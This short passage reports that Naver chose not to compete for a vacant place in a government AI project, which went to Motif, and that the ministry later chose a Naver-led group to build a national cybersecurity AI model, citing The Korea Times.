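Naver decided not to try for the vacant place, which went to Motif. In September, the ministry chose a Naver-led group for a separate project to build a national cybersecurity model, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026).
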